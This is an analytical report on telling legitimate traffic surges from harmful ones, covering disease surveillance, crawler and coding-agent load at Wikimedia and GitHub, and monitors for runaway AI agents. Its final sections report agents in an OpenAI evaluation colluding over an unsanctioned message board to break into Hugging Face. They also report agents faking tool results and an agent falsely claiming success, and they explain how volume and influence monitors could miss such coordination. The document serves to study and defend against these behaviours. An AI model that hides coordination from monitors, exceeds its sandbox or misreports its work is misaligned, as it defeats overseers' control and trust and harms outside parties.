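Publicity can make several data sources rise at once, even though such a rise seems like strong evidence of an outbreak. In the summer of 2015, a water company in northwest England found small amounts of *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite that causes diarrhea, in the public supply. On August 6 the authorities told about 300,000 households to boil their water. Elliot, Hughes and colleagues compared the month of the notice with the month before in *The potential impact of media reporting in syndromic surveillance* (2016). In the two affected districts, visits to doctors for diarrhea rose by 28.5%. Calls to NHS 111 and out-of-hours visits also rose, while two neighboring districts had no significant increase.

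The rise looked much like an outbreak, but the local investigation couldn't link any laboratory-confirmed case to the water. The timing fitted, because the water had tested positive for the parasite from July 31 and the illness usually begins five to seven days after infection. Diarrhea increased but vomiting didn't, which also fits the parasite. Laboratories tested 264 samples a week for the parasite at the height of the scare, up from 155, and most of the extra tests seem to have been negative.

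Elliot and colleagues concluded that news coverage had probably caused the rise. The authorities had also advised anyone with symptoms to seek medical help, so people who would normally have stayed at home went to a doctor. The timing of the alarms supports this explanation. None of the 16 series the researchers list for the two districts raised an alarm in the first five days of August, but four did on the day of the notice. The parasite's incubation period varies from 2 to 12 days, so infections alone would probably have produced a more gradual rise.

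This surge resembles a flash crowd because the patients were real and doctors had to see them, even though there was probably no outbreak. It also shows that checking one source against another can mislead when the sources aren't independent. The helpline and the doctors' offices were both dealing with people who had heard the same news. The laboratory tests were more useful because news coverage doesn't affect whether a sample tests positive.

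Even laboratory reports can mislead if they leave out negative results. Salmon and colleagues describe a rise in German reports of campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning, during a 2011 outbreak of dangerous *E. coli*. Doctors were ordering more tests for stomach infections, so they found more campylobacter cases. Germany's system recorded only positive results, so analysts couldn't adjust for the extra testing.

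Web searches are even more sensitive to news, because searching takes less effort than seeing a doctor. Google Flu Trends, which began in 2008, estimated flu activity from searches for related terms. In the winter of 2012–13, its estimate of flu-like illness in the United States reached roughly twice the official figure, which came from doctors' reports. Heavy news coverage had probably led many healthy people to search for flu, and the service treated their searches as signs of illness. Changes to Google's search suggestions may also have contributed. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

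### Early warning and reassurance

Many American systems grew out of the fear of bioterrorism after the anthrax letters of 2001. The statistician Michael Stoto and others soon questioned whether symptom counts could reveal an attack early enough to help. Smith, Elliot and colleagues, who run England's system, partly agree. They write in *Syndromic surveillance* (2019) that very few such systems could detect a small number of early cases, particularly if the symptoms vary. Someone with Legionnaires' disease, a severe form of pneumonia, might report a cough, a headache or a fever, so a handful of patients would go unnoticed among thousands of others with the same complaints.

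Early warning has worked better for large seasonal epidemics. In the English pilot, calls about colds and flu rose before laboratory reports did. That helps hospitals prepare, but an agency already expects flu every winter and only needs to learn when it will start.

Smith and colleagues reply that these systems have other uses, such as measuring the effects of a heat wave or showing that an incident has done no noticeable harm. After an oil depot north of London exploded in 2005 and sent smoke over southeast England, officials watched calls and visits to doctors for breathing problems and found no sign of a wider effect on health.

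Such reassurance depends on the detection rate. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an incident has made people ill. If the system would detect 95% of such incidents, the absence of an alarm lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If it would detect only 30%, the chance is still about 7%. The absence of an alarm is therefore good evidence against widespread illness but weak evidence against a small cluster, which the system is less likely to detect.

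Reassurance is especially valuable at mass gatherings. During the London 2012 Olympics, England's agency reported on its counts every day. According to Smith and colleagues, the people in charge had said beforehand that a raw list of alarms would be little help, which led to the two-stage scoring. At the Tokyo Olympics in 2021, according to *Multisource surveillance conducted by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government*, officials collected data from several systems by 3 p.m. each day and assessed them with national experts by video conference. Local health centers helped verify the reports.

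### Baselines after COVID-19

Past counts are useful only if people still seek care in the same way. Elliot and colleagues' history of the English service lists 13 versions of its data systems in 25 years. When NHS 111 replaced an older helpline in 2013, analysts had to adjust their baselines even though the two services recorded similar complaints.

COVID-19 restrictions nearly eliminated flu in the winter of 2020–21, and that winter then became part of later baselines. Suppose a district had 1,000 flu-like cases in each of four winters and 100 in the fifth. The average is 820, so an ordinary winter would look 22% above normal. The Farrington algorithm's protection against past outbreaks doesn't correct this, because it reduces the weight only of unusually high counts. The odd winter also makes the data look more variable, which raises the alert limit and could hide a real outbreak. An analyst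 can avoid both errors by leaving that winter out, but the baseline then has less data.

Analysts also need to check for ordinary data faults, which can hide an outbreak if they lower the count. In September 2025 UKHSA was investigating a possible coding problem in online assessments from southeast England, and advised readers to treat recent trends there with caution. A year later it was looking into an apparent drop in visits at a few emergency departments.

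### Where the comparison with network traffic fails

Laboratory tests can often identify the microbe that made a patient ill, so epidemiologists can settle some doubtful alarms within days. Network operators lack this advantage and may never learn whether a surge in traffic was malicious.

Epidemiologists also have more time than network operators. England's analysts review alarms once a day, and an outbreak may last for weeks. The flood against the betting site lasted 87 seconds, which is too short for an analyst to score it on four points and call a consultant.

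False alarms also do less harm in disease surveillance than in a program that blocks traffic. When England's system raises one, an analyst spends time on it, but patients still see their doctors. The agency can therefore tolerate a precision below 1%, which is usually too low for blocking traffic.

Attackers can adapt to a network filter, but microbes don't adapt to a health agency's thresholds. Each patient can also add only a few contacts to the day's total, so a large rise in the count usually means that many people sought care. On a network, one faulty program can send thousands of requests a second.

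## Wikimedia and GitHub: growth driven by crawlers and coding agents

Much of the recent growth in traffic to Wikipedia and GitHub comes from programs that are doing what their owners want. Crawlers fetch web pages automatically, often to collect text and pictures for AI developers. Coding agents are AI programs that write and submit software at a programmer's request. Both sites have had to handle surges while their ordinary traffic was growing fast.

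### Jimmy Carter's death

When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia page received more than 2.8 million views in a day. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, considered that manageable. But many people also played a 90-minute video of Carter's 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, which doubled the foundation's normal network traffic. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) report in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that for about an hour, a few of the foundation's internet connections filled up completely and pages loaded slowly for some readers. An alarm alerted the engineers, who moved traffic to other connections.

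This was a flash crowd, which Wikimedia had built its network to withstand. Three foundation employees who wrote about the congestion blame crawlers for it. Between January 2024 and April 2025, the bandwidth used to download images, videos and other media grew by 50%, largely because programs were collecting openly licensed pictures for AI models.

Suppose a connection can carry 280 units of traffic and normally carried 100 before the crawlers came. A popular video that added 150 would have brought the total to 250, which the connection could carry. Once crawlers have raised normal traffic to 150, the same video brings the total to 300, which is more than the connection can carry. A forecast that adapted to the growth would have kept the alarm's baseline accurate, but it couldn't have restored the spare capacity that the crawlers used up.

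The explanation is plausible, though Mueller and colleagues didn't publish the connections' capacity or say how much of the 50% growth had happened by December. Only a few connections filled up, and rerouting relieved them, so uneven distribution of traffic probably contributed too.

### Why a crawler's page view costs more

Wikimedia keeps copies of recently requested pages in data centers around the world. If the nearest center has a copy, it answers the request. Otherwise the request travels to a core data center, which uses more of Wikimedia's resources. Readers tend to want the same popular pages, so nearby copies serve most of them. Crawlers read pages in bulk, including many that hardly anyone else opens, so more of their requests reach the core.

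While moving some systems, Wikimedia's engineers noticed that only a fraction of the requests reaching the core came from programs that ran JavaScript, as browsers usually do. They attributed at least 65% of this resource-intensive traffic to bots, which made only about 35% of page views. If both percentages cover the same sites, an average bot view produced about 3.4 times as much of it as a human view (0.65/0.35 divided by 0.35/0.65). A chart of page views would therefore understate the load from crawlers.

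Crawlers spread their requests over nearly everything a site has, unlike both the crowds and the worm that Jung and colleagues studied.

Heavy resource use doesn't prove that traffic comes from bots, however. Petrillo and Müller, in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, describe the surge of readers after the election of Pope Leo XIV on May 8, 2025. Editors kept updating the article, which made the stored copies out of date, so even requests for a very popular page could reach the core.

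In April 2025 Wikimedia updated its policy for robots. Wikimedia asks robot operators to use downloadable copies of its data where possible, and limits media file downloads to two simultaneous requests and a total speed of 25 megabits per second. The Wikipedia contributor HaeB objected that Wikimedia had offered no public bulk download of its media collection for over a decade, so people who wanted all of it had to crawl it.

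Pew Research Center (2026) puts Wikipedia's text, images, videos and other files at roughly 775 terabytes, which would take nearly eight years to download at the speed limit of 25 megabits per second. A company in a hurry therefore has a reason to spread its requests over many addresses. Mueller replied that crawlers also take content that Wikimedia already provides in bulk, and that their operators probably prefer one tool that works on every site. Better bulk downloads would therefore help researchers but might not reduce commercial crawling much.

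### Bots that Wikimedia had counted as people

A site can keep bots out of its human baseline only if it recognizes them. In May and June 2025, Wikimedia recorded unusually high numbers of apparently human visits, many of them from Brazil. According to heise online's *Wikipedia*, the foundation updated its bot detection, reexamined traffic from March to August, and concluded that a large portion of the extra visits came from bots designed to evade detection. After the correction, human page views were about 8% lower than a year earlier, Pew Research Center reports.

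A forecast trained on the original figures would have learned the bots' visits as human demand and expected too many readers the following May.

When Pew analyzed page views, it added its own check by excluding articles that got less than 5% or more than 95% of their views from mobile devices, because other researchers associate such extremes with bots. It also excluded the article on Cleopatra, whose count was inflated because Google's voice assistant used her as an example query. People may well have made those requests, but they did so after software suggested it.

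Pew reports more than 88 billion bot views in 2025, compared with an average of about 185 billion human views a year over the past decade. Bots would then account for about a third of all views, close to Wikimedia's 35%. But both figures depend on the same detection system and would miss any bots it still misclassifies as human.

### GitHub's growth in 2026

GitHub began a plan in October 2025 to increase its capacity tenfold. By February 2026 it had decided to design for 30 times its existing scale. In *An update on GitHub availability*, GitHub (2026) named the rapid spread of coding agents since late December as the main reason. The company's April figures and those in GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) show how unevenly activity grew:

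| Monthly activity | April 2026 | August 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 1.4 billion | 2.9 billion | 107% |
| Merged pull requests (accepted proposals to change code) | 90 million | 130 million | 44% |
| New repositories (projects) | 20 million | 24 million | 20% |

Commits grew by about 20% a month. At that pace, a monitor with a fixed threshold of three times the April level would go off after about six months and stay on, even without a surge. Raising every baseline by the same percentage wouldn't work either, because the number of new repositories grew much more slowly than the number of commits.

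More than 40% of GitHub pull requests in September began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). The number of these requests rose about sixfold, to 110 million. Based on these figures, other pull requests also increased, from about 90 million to as many as 165 million. Agents' first drafts therefore account for more than half of the total growth, although agents may have helped with the other requests too.

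GitHub's engineers also reported 7.38 billion commits in September, more than five times the number a year earlier, and the company counted 34.3 billion over the year to September 30. These totals almost certainly use a different definition from the table. If no month through April exceeded 1.4 billion and none from May to August exceeded 2.9 billion, those 11 months contain at most 21.4 billion commits. Adding September's 7.38 billion still leaves the sum at least 5.5 billion short of the reported 34.3 billion. Joining the two series would show commits jumping two and a half times between August and September, mostly because of the change in counting.

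GitHub added 4 million processor cores and 160 petabytes of storage during the year, according to *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* (Tom's Hardware). In *Inside GitHub's new Git storage architecture*, Raman and Celenza (2026) describe a redesign that lets thousands of agents upload changes to one repository at once. A monitor set up a few years ago could easily have flagged so many simultaneous uploads as an attack.

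### The outage of August 17

On August 17, 2026, GitHub's traffic reached a new peak, and the service had an outage that lasted more than seven and a half hours. In its August report, GitHub (2026) says the outage began when a sidecar, a helper program that handles a service's network connections, reached its limit on simultaneous requests. According to Techzine's *GitHub outage escalates due to a bug in VS Code*, an autoscaler should have added capacity, but its rule tracked the main service's load instead of the sidecar's.

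Requests backed up, and several load balancers in one data center ran out of room to track connections. Logins then slowed or failed across many services. Windows Central's *GitHub is down and so is Copilot* (2026) quotes a status message reporting error rates of about 20% for the website and API and about 50% for some downloads.

A retry storm slowed the recovery. Errors triggered a bug that made VS Code, a widely used code editor, send repeated requests, which sharply increased the load on an internal login service. Engineers moved some traffic to another data center and reduced retries. They then blocked the requests causing the loop and shut down the overloaded load-balancer processes, and service recovered broadly and immediately. Because they took these last two steps at about the same time, the effect of the block alone is unclear.

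Growing demand started this surge and faulty software prolonged it, so the right response changed during the outage. GitHub first needed more capacity for its customers and later had to stop the retries.

Other incidents that summer followed a similar course. On August 6 a routine update briefly took some servers out of use and overloaded the rest, which had little spare capacity. Machines then kept retrying jobs that GitHub had already withdrawn, which made the backlog worse. A surge can also begin without a rise in demand. In July an expired security certificate disconnected machines that run customers' jobs, and GitHub (2026) reports that the machines' attempts to reconnect slowed its API by three to four seconds per request.

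On August 26, a burst of events overloaded a database during the daily peak. Engineers limited incoming work by hand, but at first set the limits slightly too high to protect the database. GitHub plans to add a circuit breaker that would automatically reduce incoming work when the database shows signs of stress. Like Chen and Heidemann's NEWS, it would act on the overload without first identifying the cause.

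*GitHub availability report* (Oleksy, 2026) lists two incidents in September, but Oleksy's report for October lists eight. These monthly counts include software faults and failures at outside suppliers, so they are a poor measure of whether GitHub's capacity has caught up with demand.

### Automated traffic that GitHub blocked

GitHub did treat one surge as abuse. On June 8, 2026, automated requests from signed-out senders overloaded the servers that handle pages such as pull requests and software releases. About 17% of signed-out requests to those pages timed out on average, and about 34% did at the peak. Engineers ended the incident after two hours by blocking requests that matched an anomalous pattern, according to GitHub (2026).

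Signed-in users noticed nothing because GitHub serves signed-out visitors from separate machines. GitHub (2026) reports that a severe spike in searches the previous December didn't affect them either. But the separation doesn't protect every legitimate user. Some customers' automated jobs failed on June 8 because they downloaded releases from the affected servers.

GitHub called the June traffic "abusive" but didn't publish the pattern or say who had sent it. The block's success suggests that the pattern matched most of the requests causing the overload. It is weak evidence of intent, since a badly written crawler can overload a server too. It also doesn't show how many legitimate requests matched, and some of GitHub's older emergency rules later turned ordinary visitors away. GitHub was more cautious about the April 27 overload of its search system, which it attributed to a "likely" botnet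 attack.

On May 26, GitHub's account-review software caused an outage by wrongly suspending the company's own account behind GitHub Actions, the service that runs customers' automated tests and other jobs. No newly queued jobs could start for 96 minutes. GitHub (2026) doesn't explain what made the account look suspicious, but an account that handles jobs for so many customers would be unusual by almost any measure. Engineers have since added a list of service accounts that automated systems can't suspend.

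### Neither a crowd nor an attack

Most of this growth doesn't fit the three usual explanations for a surge: a crowd of people, an attack or runaway activity. The traffic comes from crawlers and agents, whose owners generally need the site to work and so don't want to take it down. It isn't runaway activity in the strict sense, because somebody wants the pictures or the code, although agents can also trigger one another. Many crawlers belong in Clayton's middle group, between legitimate and malicious traffic.

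Individual requests can be legitimate even when the total does harm. Petrillo and Müller note that several teams at a large company may collect the same Wikimedia data, and that the company doesn't always know about all of its traffic. If five teams each download a file once, each request is reasonable, but Wikimedia has served the file four more times than the company needed.

Recent traffic is also a poor guide to what is normal. The security company DataDome counted nearly 25 billion requests from AI crawlers and agents in the third quarter of 2026, 41.5% more than in the second (Pogorelec, 2026, *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*). The third quarter accounted for nearly half of the total for the first nine months of the year. DataDome sees only its own customers' traffic, so some of the growth could come from changes in its customer base.

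A site that can forecast this traffic accurately still has to decide how much of it to serve. Wikimedia wants to give priority to human readers and to uses that support its mission, and it asks heavy commercial users to pay for a separate service. To enforce this policy, it needs to know who is sending the requests.

### Declared names and signed identities

A bot can identify itself by putting a name in its user agent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon use different names for bots that collect training data, index pages for AI search and fetch pages when users ask questions, so a site can refuse the training bots and still appear in AI search results. But the sender writes the name, and Petrillo and Müller warn that anyone can pretend to be "AIbot". Some companies also publish the internet addresses their bots use. Addresses are harder to fake, but they are a poor way to identify a bot that shares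 cloud machines with other programs.

A cryptographic signature provides stronger evidence. One scheme, called Web Bot Auth, works as follows:

1. The bot's operator creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its own website.
2. The bot uses the private key to sign parts of each request, including the name of the site it is visiting and an expiration time.
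3. The site looks up the operator's public key and checks the signature against it.

A valid signature shows that the sender has the operator's private key. An impostor who copies only the bot's name fails the check. An impostor who intercepts a signed request can't use it at a different site, because the signature covers the original site's name. The signature also expires soon.

The signature doesn't show what the bot will do or whether the person using it is honest. An attacker can set up a website and sign requests, and someone who steals a private key can impersonate its owner. A missing signature is weak evidence of anything, because ordinary browsers and many harmless programs don't sign their requests.

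Verified identities are still useful because they let a site set a separate baseline and limit for each operator. If one bot sends ten times its usual traffic, the site can slow that bot without affecting the others. Wikimedia's defenses often lack that precision. Petrillo and Müller say it is hard to tell one robot user from another, so a response to one bot can affect everyone who reuses the content.

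However, a service can know who is sending its traffic and still lack the capacity to handle it. GitHub requires an account to upload code, so it could already identify the accounts behind its growing number of commits, yet its systems failed in August.

### Impersonation in both directions

In one week of October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular AI agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and returned an error. Attackers were trying stolen usernames and passwords, according to figures from the security company Cequence in Pogorelec (2026), *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*. These fake visits outnumbered all the genuine agent visits Cequence counted across five industries that week by about three to two.

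A site that relied on the name would have had to admit or refuse both the attackers and the customers who used the real agent. If the real agent signed all its requests, the marketplace could have solved this problem by rejecting every unsigned request that used the agent's name.

Cequence also found a real agent posing as a person using an ordinary desktop browser. In September, the day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent, new automated traffic appeared at a telecom company. Within three weeks, it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The agent signed in, passed extra security checks, looked at bills and put devices in shopping carts.

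A browser update exposed the automation. The telecom company's customers took about two weeks to adopt the update, but about 98% of this traffic switched within 48 hours, as if one operator had updated all its browsers together. That is good evidence of central control, but it depended on the timing of an update, and an operator could avoid detection by updating its browsers gradually. Cequence classified more than 270,000 of the transactions as automated but not malicious, and the traffic could continue under monitoring.

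A volume alarm could easily have flagged this growth of at least 190-fold as an attack, and blocking the traffic would have shut out paying customers. Signatures would have revealed the agent only if its operator chose to use them, and sites that block every declared bot give operators a reason not to use them.

DataDome's figures for Meta's personal agent, Muse, show that the usual signs of human and automated traffic can conflict. In a sample of Muse's traffic, 99.3% of requests came from cloud and content delivery networks, which normally suggests a program, but the traffic rose and fell over the day as human activity does. Both make sense if people are asking the agent to use websites for them.

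Cequence recommends judging visitors by what they do and saving extra checks for risky actions, such as payments and account changes. In its sample of 281,627 agent visits, 85% only read pages or compared products, so most visits would not trigger the extra checks. Cequence says it used this approach for a month at a company that sells to consumers and stopped 3.51 million attempts to break into accounts. Conventional bot detection would have missed about 82% of them, because it had given them low scores. Cequence sells this kind of analysis and didn't report how many legitimate logins the analysis blocked by mistake.

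## Detecting runaway activity among AI agents

AI agents can assign tasks to one another, and if each task leads to enough new ones, activity can grow without any new request from a person. An operator who sees traffic double therefore needs to know whether the increase comes from people's requests or from agents creating work for each other.

### The branching ratio

The branching ratio, *R*, is the average number of further actions that each action directly triggers. If *R* is 0.5, 100 requests from people lead to 50 further actions, those lead to 25 more, and so on, for 200 in all. As long as *R* is below 1, each outside request leads on average to

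1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *R*)

actions, counting the request itself. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit, and activity can keep growing until it runs out of capacity, money or time.

When *R* is close to 1, small changes in it have a large effect on the total number of actions. At an *R* of 0.90, each request leads to 10 actions, so 100 requests a minute produce 1,000 actions. That total doubles if people send 200 requests instead. It also doubles if demand stays the same and *R* rises to 0.95, because each request then leads to 20 actions. A chart of total actions looks the same in both cases, so volume alone isn't enough to distinguish a cascade from a rise in demand.

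The one-minute counts fluctuate more when *R* rises than when demand doubles. If the number of actions that each action triggers follows a Poisson distribution, and every chain finishes within the minute, the standard deviation of the counts is about 890 when *R* rises and about 450 when demand doubles. Activity also fades more slowly after requests stop if *R* is higher, halving in about 7 rounds of triggering at an *R* of 0.90 and in about 14 at 0.95.

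Counting outside requests separately is easier. *R* is then 1 minus the ratio of those requests to actions. With 2,000 actions, *R* is 0.90 for 200 requests and 0.95 for 100. This works only if the system records which actions came from outside.

### Self-exciting models and YouTube views

If a log contains only the times of events, researchers can estimate *R* with a Hawkes model, named after the statistician Alan Hawkes, who introduced it in 1971. Such models are called self-exciting because each event temporarily makes others more likely, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. The expected rate of events at time *t* is

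λ(*t*) = μ(*t*) + Σ φ(*t* − *t*ᵢ),

where μ is the rate of events with outside causes, and each earlier event, at time *t*ᵢ, adds φ, which fades as time passes. The total area under φ is *R*.

Crane and Sornette (2008), in *Robust Dynamic Classes Revealed by Measuring the Response Function of a Social System*, used a model of this kind to study daily views of nearly five million YouTube videos. About 90% of the videos had little activity or only random fluctuations. Crane and Sornette sorted the bursts in the others by their shape:

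| Cause of the burst | Before the peak | Views 10 days after the peak, compared with 1 day after |
|---|---|---|
| Outside event, little sharing | Sudden jump | About 4% |
| Outside event, much sharing | Sudden jump | About 25% |
| Sharing alone | Gradual rise | About 63% |

The percentages follow from the model's predicted rates of decline. An operator could use the same idea to look for an outside cause, but most of the evidence arrives after the peak, when the damage may already be done. A high *R* can also be harmless. People who recommend a video to their friends produce a self-exciting crowd, and an agent that divides a large job among ten others may be doing what its owner wants.

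Changing outside demand can also look like self-excitation. Filimonov and Sornette (2015) showed this for financial trading in *Apparent Criticality and Calibration Issues in the Hawkes Self-Excited Point Process Model*. A model that assumes a steady outside rate can produce estimates of *R* close to 1, like those reported earlier for some markets, when that rate is changing.

Changes in outside demand can make the estimate of *R* much too high. With steady demand, a Hawkes model predicts that the variance of the counts divided by their average will be 1/(1 − *R*)², provided each count covers a long enough period. Suppose independent requests arrive at 100 a minute half the time and 300 a minute the other half, and trigger nothing. The average is 200 and the variance is 10,200, a ratio of 51. Solving for *R* gives 0.86, although the true value is zero. A daily cycle or a newly launched batch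 of agents could cause this error, so the model needs a record of outside demand as well as the times of the actions.

### Following influence between agents

A monitor can track which agents affect which others instead of relying on volume. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) does this for groups of language-model agents that exchange messages, share memory and use one another's results. After each turn, its program estimates how much one agent's activity helps predict another's next behavior, beyond what the second agent's own history predicts. It puts these estimates in a matrix and calculates the two largest singular values, λ₁ and λ₂, which measure the strength of the two main patterns of influence.

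CASPIAN flags a possible cascade when λ₁ and the sum λ₁ + λ₂ both grow while the gap, 1 − λ₂/λ₁, shrinks. The researchers interpret a shrinking gap as a sign that separate paths of influence have begun to reinforce each other. If the pattern also changes abruptly or spreads over several channels, and a strong enough path connects the agents, the program raises an alarm at once. Otherwise it waits 1/gap turns (four turns for a gap of 0.25), then raises an alarm if the warning signs lasted at least half that time and the pattern changed or spread at some point.

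The researchers tested CASPIAN on 558 attack scenarios and 169 harmless ones, running each in four software frameworks for groups of agents. It caught 74% of the cascades within five turns, with rates from 63% to 83% depending on the framework and the kind of attack. With the false alarm rate set at 5%, it eventually detected 79%. A version that used only λ₁, a rough measure of growth, detected 61%. A version that tracked only messages also detected 61%, which suggests that much of the evidence was in shared memory and in the agents' use of tools.

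The false alarm rate for the five-turn results may be higher than 5%. In one framework, LLM Debate, CASPIAN caught more attacks within five turns than it detected in total at the 5% setting, which couldn't happen if both figures used the same threshold. The attacks began with planted malicious instructions, so these cascades weren't strictly runaway activity, though runaway activity might spread in a similar way. The harmless cases were runs without an attack, which don't test whether CASPIAN can cope with a sudden rise in legitimate demand.

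CASPIAN can also help an operator decide which process to stop. It correctly identified the agent where a cascade began in 73% to 86% of cases, depending on the benchmark and framework, but identified the starting agent, the main relay and the main amplifier together in only 33% to 51%.

### Loops in a single agent's work

An agent can also run away on its own by repeating steps that achieve nothing. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, looked for such behavior in twelve public collections of agent logs. They reduced each log to a sequence of activities, such as search, edit and execute, and built a map with one state for each activity plus a starting state. An arrow leads from one activity to another if the second has followed the first in past runs. The maps had only 7 to 43 states and took less than a second to build.

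The map checks each step only against the one before it, so it can miss loops. If a normal run has gone from search to edit and back to search, an agent can repeat that loop a thousand times without taking an unfamiliar step. A monitor therefore also has to consider how long the run lasts or how often it returns to the same state.

Cho and colleagues' loop monitor had a precision of 85.9% on runs by SWE-agent, a program that fixes software bugs. Its lift, which is precision divided by the share of all runs that failed, was only 1.02. About 84% of the runs must therefore have failed, so a monitor that flagged every run would have been almost as precise.

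Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, tested a monitor on an agent that failed less often. The agent attempted 361 tasks on a desktop computer and failed 71, but in 64 of those failures it still claimed success. CURA therefore ignores the agent's own verdict and watches for signs such as heavy output, repeated screens and phrases like "going in circles" in its written reasoning. It combines six signals into a score, *S*ₜ, for each step, and adds up the evidence:

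*W*ₜ = max(0, *W*ₜ₋₁ + *S*ₜ − 0.5).

The alarm goes off when *W* reaches a threshold, which was 16.97 in the main test. If every step scored 2, *W* would grow by 1.5 a step and set off the alarm at the twelfth step. After a single odd step, ordinary steps would soon bring *W* back down. The threshold was chosen using only successful runs, to keep the false alarm rate below 10%. CURA detected 42.3% of the failures, typically 31 steps before the run ended, and flagged 6.6% of the successful runs.

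Replacing the planning model with a stronger one tripled the false alarm rate. The threshold was based on the old planner's successful runs, and the new planner's successful runs looked different. An operator who upgrades a model could therefore see false alarms triple that day, even though demand hasn't changed and nothing is wrong. This is compatible with Cho and colleagues' finding that a single map fitted the logs of four language models perfectly on one set of customer service tasks. The map checks only which steps can follow one another, and models can use the same steps but differ in how long they take or how much they write.

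CURA missed most failures that were quick and quiet. It detected 22% of those in web browser tasks and none in media player or document tasks. It wasn't mainly a loop detector, since only six failed runs reached the 100-step limit, and the researchers judged four of those to be loops. They also tried a simple rule that counted repeated actions, but it flagged legitimate work, such as formatting table cells one at a time, and missed agents that kept switching between wrong approaches.

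All three studies used collections in which harmful cases were common. By Bayes' rule, their precision would fall sharply if such cases were rare:

| Monitor | Harmful share in the test | Precision in the test | Precision if 1 case in 1,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASPIAN, at 5% false alarms | 77% | 98% | 1.6% |
| CURA | 20% | 61% | 0.6% |
| Loop monitor on SWE-agent | 84% | 85.9% | 0.1% |

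If the monitors kept the same error rates outside the test, as assumed in the last column, the loop monitor would be barely better than choosing runs at random.

### How people noticed the OpenAI agents

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found one another through an unsanctioned message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research.

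This was runaway activity from OpenAI's perspective, because nobody there had asked the agents to act together and they kept drawing in other agents. To Hugging Face it was an attack, and differed from other intrusions only in that AI agents carried it out.

The agents triggered one another's work. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of them on to others. Of 30 agents whose records were sampled at random, 9 had received work that could be traced back to that sender. But the number of messages also depended on OpenAI's decisions. It peaked on July 11, after OpenAI had launched new batches of agents on July 10 and 11, and many agents' runs ended together early on July 12. A Hawkes model with a steady outside rate would count some of the effect of those launches as self-excitation. Estimating *R* would require knowing when each agent started and which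 message prompted which action.

METR didn't examine how OpenAI noticed the activity. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by one of the investigators, confirms that the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside their scope. The internal side of the story therefore comes from OpenAI's technical report:

| Date | What drew attention | What followed |
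|---|---|---|
| June 27 | An alert about a port sweep, a search for open network services | Staff linked it to the evaluation and the message board, but advised that the run needn't stop |
| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity made a shared internal service unavailable, and a monitor raised an alert | Staff found that agents had gained control of the service and took it offline, but evaluations resumed on July 7 |
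| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual identity-related API calls | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on July 20 |

Volume played a part in early July, when the agents overloaded a service. But that was before the attack on Hugging Face, and the incident response leaders didn't yet understand the significance of the agents' communication. The alert that led OpenAI to its own agents was about the kind of request they were making. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI still didn't know it was responsible when it contacted Hugging Face on July 17.

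Hugging Face had found the intrusion independently. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company says it detected and analyzed the intrusion largely with its own AI.

The messages would have been hard to detect by volume. The 70,000 messages averaged fewer than ten a minute over a little more than five days, and they came from a small share of the agents in the evaluation. The actual traffic was higher, since agents also read the board and each message may have involved several requests. But a service used by tens of thousands of agents could easily receive that much traffic for ordinary reasons.

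CASPIAN might also have performed poorly, because it starts from a list of which agents can influence which others. OpenAI believed that these agents were isolated, so a list based on the intended design would have shown no connections between them. A record of outside requests would have had a similar gap. If an agent acts on a note that another agent left in shared storage, the log may not link the two, and the estimate of *R* will then be too low.

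OpenAI has since added volume-based detection and tools that look for intrusions and stolen data to the protections on its research network. It is also expanding its monitoring of agents' written reasoning. OpenAI says the current version of this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made it in hindsight. The monitor's false alarm rate on ordinary runs also matters, because OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

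### What a volume monitor can contribute

A volume monitor is cheap, and it works even when agents communicate in a form that nobody anticipated. It is also less vulnerable to false reports than a monitor that relies on an agent's own account, because an agent can't lower a packet count kept by separate network equipment just by describing its work differently. METR found that agents had deliberately faked tool results in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though these were small tests. OpenAI says the tampering it observed didn't affect the logs its monitors use.

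Simple counts can perform well. When Kumar and colleagues compared complete runs, the total amount of text an agent had produced separated failures from successes almost as well as CURA's full set of signals, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. CURA did better at raising the alarm during a run. With a target of at most 10% false alarms, it detected 41% of failures in a separate test, compared with 34% for an alarm based only on the amount of text. At the strictest setting, the text-based alarm detected slightly more failures than CURA, 27% compared with 24%.

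Volume is most useful when *R* is above 1, since activity will eventually cross almost any threshold. If each round of triggering takes a minute and *R* is 1.2, 10 actions a minute grow to 10,000 in about 38 minutes. If *R* is 2, it takes 10 minutes. A hard limit on actions per request would stop such a process without anyone having to identify its cause, but it would also stop some large jobs that people wanted.

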